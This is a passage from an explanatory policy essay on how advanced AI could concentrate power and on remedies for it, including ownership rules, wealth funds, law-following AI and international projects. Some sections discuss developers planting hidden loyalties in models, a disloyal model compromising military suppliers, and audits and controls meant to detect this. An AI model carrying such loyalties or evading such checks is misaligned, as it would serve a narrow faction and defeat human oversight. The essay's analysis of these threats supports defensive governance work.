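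For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. Power centralisation came fourth in average severity, almost level with the top three:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe as usual | Chance with safeguards |
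|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its exact rank means little. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

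The 18% covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss above $100 billion counts as catastrophic, as does the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

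The experts expected safeguards to cut the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about 40%. One participant explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". For nearly all the risks, the experts gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments, so reducing the danger from concentrated power would depend on the two groups most likely to hold that power.

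### Power in the hands of the executive

On the evidence of 2026, the US government can still override an AI company, which counts against the idea that whoever has the best model automatically has the upper hand. The way it intervened is less reassuring about the concentration of power. Congress passed no law for any of these interventions, and a few officials acted through confidential letters, private requests and a framework they would not publish. Axios titled its article on the result *Trump's shadow AI policy*.

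Such a system is open to abuse, even if nobody has abused it yet. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly includes its own party's headquarters, but not the opposition's, among the "trusted partners" who get a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute fears that officials who can block a company's revenue could begin with reasonable safety demands and then start dictating what the model may say. Both worries apply to a president of any party.

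The opposite worry is that a government without such powers could do nothing about a model that really was dangerous. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants disclosure, judicial review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and could hold hearings immediately, but a new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

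The government's position also depends on having alternatives. It could punish Anthropic without much harm to itself because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon and most federal work did not yet depend on any AI model. If one company pulled far ahead, or if agencies came to run on a single company's system, dropping that company would hurt the government too.

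## What could keep control of AI widely shared, and at what cost?

Some proposals would preserve the choice of AI suppliers that the US government had in 2026 and extend it to smaller countries and ordinary users. Others would let a few people own advanced AI, but share out the income from it or restrict what the owners can do.

The most drastic proposal would restrict the manufacture of intelligence itself, the first step in the argument. The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide authority to decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, a size that OpenAI's GPT-2 passed in 2019. Drago and Laine object that such an authority would concentrate power dramatically, and they note that PauseAI itself concedes that centralising AI could create a single point of failure. Amodei's plan would only slow the leaders, and the remaining remedies let development continue.

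### Spreading ownership

Antitrust law lets governments sue companies that abuse their market power. Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it can't deal with AI alone. A case can take years and covers one company's conduct at a time, and American courts have narrowed the law over the past four decades. They would add rules of the kind that governments apply to networks and utilities:

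- Structural separation could stop a cloud company from also developing AI models.
- Non-discrimination rules could make it serve competing developers on equal terms.
- Interoperability rules could let customers switch or combine suppliers easily.
- Rate regulation could limit its prices.

A non-discrimination rule would help most if a developer needed chips that none of the five largest owners wanted to rent to it. Separation would weaken Google, but it would also eliminate whatever Google saves by combining chips, data centres and models. Goldstein and Salib's case against regulating AI prices is convincing for models but has little bearing on chips and cloud computing.

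Regulation also shifts power to the regulator. An official who can set a company's prices and decide whom it must serve can reward friends and punish critics. The June export controls had already raised suspicions of this. The main American measures of 2026 dealt with security and safety but did not address ownership.

Governments could also own some of the chips. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) gives the European Union's AI Factories and America's National AI Research Resource as examples of public compute. But governments would have to keep buying chips to maintain their share. At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's AI compute was about 1 million H100 equivalents, slightly less than Anthropic was using. If a government bought that much and then stopped, its share would fall to 1.5% after one year of growth at the recent rate, and below 0.5% after two. Maintaining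 a 5% share would take about 5% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure, or nearly $50 billion a year.

Open weights spread ownership of the models, and the US government has so far chosen not to ban them. But Lovén argues that open weights and public compute each fail without the other. If only a few companies own enough chips, they decide who can run or examine an open model. If public data centres offer only closed models, their managers decide who gets access. A government could require its centres to offer open models, but the officials who allocate computing time would still control access.

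Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, firms owned by their users, which have historically resisted monopolies and shared out wealth. A cooperative of hospitals or small firms could plausibly run an open model. Training a frontier model would be much harder, because the cooperative would have to raise as much money as the companies its members wanted to stop depending on.

### Sharing the income

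Even if few people own AI, many could receive income from it. Under a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed this in 2020, reasoning that the promise would cost companies little while such profits were still unlikely.

The promise could also cost companies little. Suppose each company pledged half of any profit above 0.1% of world output. In Goldstein and Salib's economy of 2045, that threshold is $672 billion, and each of the four AI companies earns $100 billion, so none would owe anything. The largest profits might go to the owners of chips or land, who have made no such pledge.

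A company can also remove limits it has set on itself. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, although its charitable foundation kept about a quarter of the shares.

A public wealth fund owns shares, so it doesn't rely on promises. Norway's oil fund already holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including some in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians will gain if AI makes those companies richer. Most countries would have to start from very little. A tenth of Anthropic, at its mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, would be worth about $280 per American, or $12 per person on Earth. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, that stake would be worth $28,000 per American, still less than a tenth of what Norway's fund holds for each inhabitant. A fund would therefore need stakes across the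 industry, preferably bought before prices rose.

A government that relies on AI dividends needs its taxpayers less, so Kulveit and colleagues' warning about payments funded by AI applies here too. Giving the shares directly to citizens would avoid that, but people who need money may sell them. Drago and Laine point to Russia in the 1990s, where a few oligarchs acquired the country's resources during a sudden economic transition. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the owners would then depend on courts and governments to protect shares they could not defend on their own.

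### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine's preferred remedy is to slow the replacement of human work. If AI makes people more productive, companies and governments keep earning from people and so have a reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that do part of a job, such as finding information or carrying out a plan, while a person chooses the goals and judges the results. They compare this person to a chief executive, who can run a company even if every task has an employee who does it better.

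Drago and Laine would also make it easy for small firms to adapt models to their own knowledge and help them keep their data away from the large developers. Later, when few people could compete with AI, each person would have an AI agent aligned to their wishes. The agent would earn money, and the state would tax its owner's income. Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that humans stayed in charge.

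*The Intelligence Curse* proposes building AI tools that need a person, but its own account of automation provides the best argument against this plan. An earlier chapter describes an AI that works better when people don't interrupt it, and predicts that competitors will crush any firm that keeps its staff. A tool designed to need a person would lose in the same way once the person added nothing. *The Intelligence Curse* presents the plan as a temporary remedy that gives people time to organise politically and acquire a share of the AI economy.

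That time may be shorter than Drago and Laine expected. In 2025 they estimated that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks reliably, assuming that the length of tasks it could handle kept doubling every seven months. At Tadepalli's more recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the same 12 or so doublings would take a little over four years. Drago and Laine were also encouraged by the popularity of Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge, but by 2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code.

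The personal agents would last longer, but only while their owners' taste or local knowledge made them worth more than other people's agents. Without that advantage, an agent's income would depend on how much compute its owner could afford, and the plan would become another way of sharing capital.

### Limiting what owners can do

Forethought focuses on the final step, when owners turn AI into lasting power. Its basic rule is that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives, plant hidden loyalties in later models. Developers would write this rule into the documents that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Governments would accept similar limits in their contracts with AI companies.

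Since training can fail, Forethought also proposes dividing command over military AI. Different officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still have to persuade human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large group of weapons could require approval from several people.

Requiring several officers to approve an order can block lawful orders as well as illegal ones. If five officers must agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an illegal order, the order gets through once in 100,000 times. But if each has a 95% chance of approving a lawful order in time, more than a fifth of lawful orders fail, which an army at war may find unacceptable.

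To look for hidden loyalties, auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. Hiring an outside auditor, as six companies promised in the White House accord, is much easier than granting this much access. A developer could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that others could check whether anyone had altered it, but the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody introduced during training.

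Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could subvert the whole army. The suppliers would also have to rely on different AI projects, because a disloyal model that helped design every supplier's weapons could compromise them all. But competition among suppliers also weakens a developer that wants to restrain the government, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Limits on government use would be stronger if they were set by a law that bound every supplier.

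Under Forethought's proposal, access to the most capable models would depend on what they can do. AI that excels at political strategy would be shared with the public if possible, and otherwise with employees, auditors and all the main parties. Organisations that protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several branches of government would oversee it. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) similarly proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to supervise an automated executive, which would otherwise become too powerful for them to control. A parliament would gain little independence if it rented its AI from the executive.

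Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hopes that doing so would hurt the leader and be easy to notice. That might deter a leader who is only tempted to remove them, but probably not one desperate to stay in office.

### Who chooses the objectives?

AI that obeys the law can still serve its owner at everyone else's expense. Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that most conflicts over AI are about which objective it should pursue. For example, if a company uses AI to reject job applicants who might join a union, the system is working as intended. Whoever controls the data, compute, expertise and energy chooses the objective, so Kasy wants the people a system affects to share in that choice.

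He doesn't think individual rights over data can achieve this. Suppose patients share their medical records with an insurer under a system that perfectly protects their identities. The insurer can still learn which visible characteristics predict a disease, then refuse cover to everyone who has them, including people who shared nothing. The pattern in the data harms the whole group, even though each patient's choice to share was harmless to that patient.

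Kasy suggests two ways people could make such decisions together. A panel of affected people, chosen by lot like a jury, could meet regularly, hear evidence and decide. In a "liquid democracy", everyone could vote on each important question or hand their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on in turn.

This could work well for a system with one clear objective and an identifiable group of affected people, such as the software that sets delivery drivers' pay. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because its users set its immediate goals. Citizens could choose what a developer rewards in training and still have no say over what an army asks the finished model to do. A panel would also need legal authority over the owners, and it might still be debating one model when the company released the next. But unlike most of the other remedies, Kasy's would be worth having even if AI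 never replaced most workers.

### More hands, more dangers

Spreading powerful AI makes domination harder but gives more people dangerous tools. Suppose, for example, that each organisation with a dangerous AI system has a 10% chance of wanting to dominate everyone else, and that domination succeeds only if all of them want it. Each also has a 1% chance of letting its system reach somebody who causes a catastrophe.

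| Organisations with the system | Chance of domination | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 63% |

With these invented numbers, adding a second holder removes most of the danger of domination, but every added holder increases the danger of catastrophe. The balance would change if the holders conspired, or if misuse of the system could do little harm. Forethought reaches a similar position without numbers. It considers a single holder the worst case for coups, recommends sharing dangerous abilities among several trusted institutions, and thinks developers can safely make most other abilities public.

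Even a few leaks could be too many if the tool were destructive enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

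His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

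Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. If one person in a million were willing to cause it, there would be about 8,000 such people. The threat of punishment would not deter them, so states would have to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom describes a possible system for preventing dangerous acts by individuals. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Preventing dangers from states would also require strong global governance.

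He treats the hypothesis as an open question and deliberately says almost nothing about the disadvantages of these remedies. Those disadvantages are severe, since the tags would help a ruler find every dissident. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Drago and Laine would ease the trade-off by improving defences. Laboratories that make DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences, cities could test waste water for new diseases, and AI could rewrite old, insecure software. They want governments to fund this work as the United States funded Operation Warp Speed, its programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. They also expect a major attack using AI to bring demands for emergency powers that governments rarely give back, so better defences would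 protect liberty too. But some weapons may have no good defence, and Bostrom suggests nuclear weapons are an example.

### One project or several?

Governments could try to limit how many groups have dangerous AI by combining frontier development in one project, an idea that goes back to Good's oracle under the United Nations. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several. One project would end the race among Western companies and might protect its models better, since thieves can target the least secure of several projects.

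A single project would also be a more attractive target. China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model weights, which could intensify the race between the two countries. No Western competitor would be left to expose hidden loyalties. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with worse AI.

The founders of a centralised AI project could let other companies sell access to its models and limit its right to lobby politicians. But once the project was powerful enough, it might ignore those limits, whereas competing companies restrain one another without needing anyone's permission. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain.

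An international project would try to add restraints from outside the leading country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world, sharing power only if it chose to. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill therefore argues for an international project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

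His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines it in detail. A small group of democracies would found the AI project, with voting power tied to their investment, and would forbid frontier training elsewhere. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any decision that needed a simple majority. Its partners' protection would therefore depend on which decisions needed a larger majority, and on whether some of the chips and model weights were physically out of Washington's reach.

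The plan has two large political obstacles. The United States would have to share control of a technology in which its companies already lead, and China would have to accept a ban on competing or face pressure to comply. MacAskill published the proposal in January 2026 as work in progress and did not plan to pursue it further.

### The Manchester Compact

A looser international agreement has more political support. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

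- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, will propose international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. This could help governments without their own frontier developers, which would otherwise have to trust American or Chinese companies. But the institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Nobody yet knows, therefore, how to guarantee that the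 guardrail about controlling AI will hold.

Openness and independent checks would make a secret seizure of power harder, but none of the guardrails addresses who owns AI or who receives the income from it. People who agree that AI should do "what we want" may also disagree about who "we" are. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers might be satisfied with AI that obeyed them. The G20 also has no power to enforce its agreements.

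The Manchester summit is planned for November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), which is late for a warning about an approaching tipping point. By Todd's extrapolation, AI would be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research about a month later.

### The remedies compared

| Measure | Step it addresses | Main cost | In time if progress is fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
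| Antitrust and utility-style rules | Few own AI | More power for regulators | Antitrust cases no; rules only if they pass soon |
| Public compute | Few own AI | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Only with rapid, continuous buying |
| Open weights | Few own AI | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Available now, but a lag of months would matter more |
| Wealth funds and windfall commitments | Owners receive most of the income | Governments may need taxpayers less | Yes, if the shares or promises are in place beforehand |
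| Tools that make people more productive | AI replaces most human work | Lower efficiency once AI works better alone | They gain a few years at most |
| Law-following AI, audits, several suppliers and shared access | Owners gain power and keep it | Slower research and military decisions | Yes, if they come before AI runs armies and ministries |
| Democratic choice of objectives | Owners decide what AI is for | Slow decisions | Unlikely for frontier models |
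| A single international project | Rival owners race, and one may dominate | A single point of failure | Only if governments agree before one project is far ahead |
| Manchester Compact | Owners act in secret | Little, but no enforcement | Doubtful with a summit in late 2027 |
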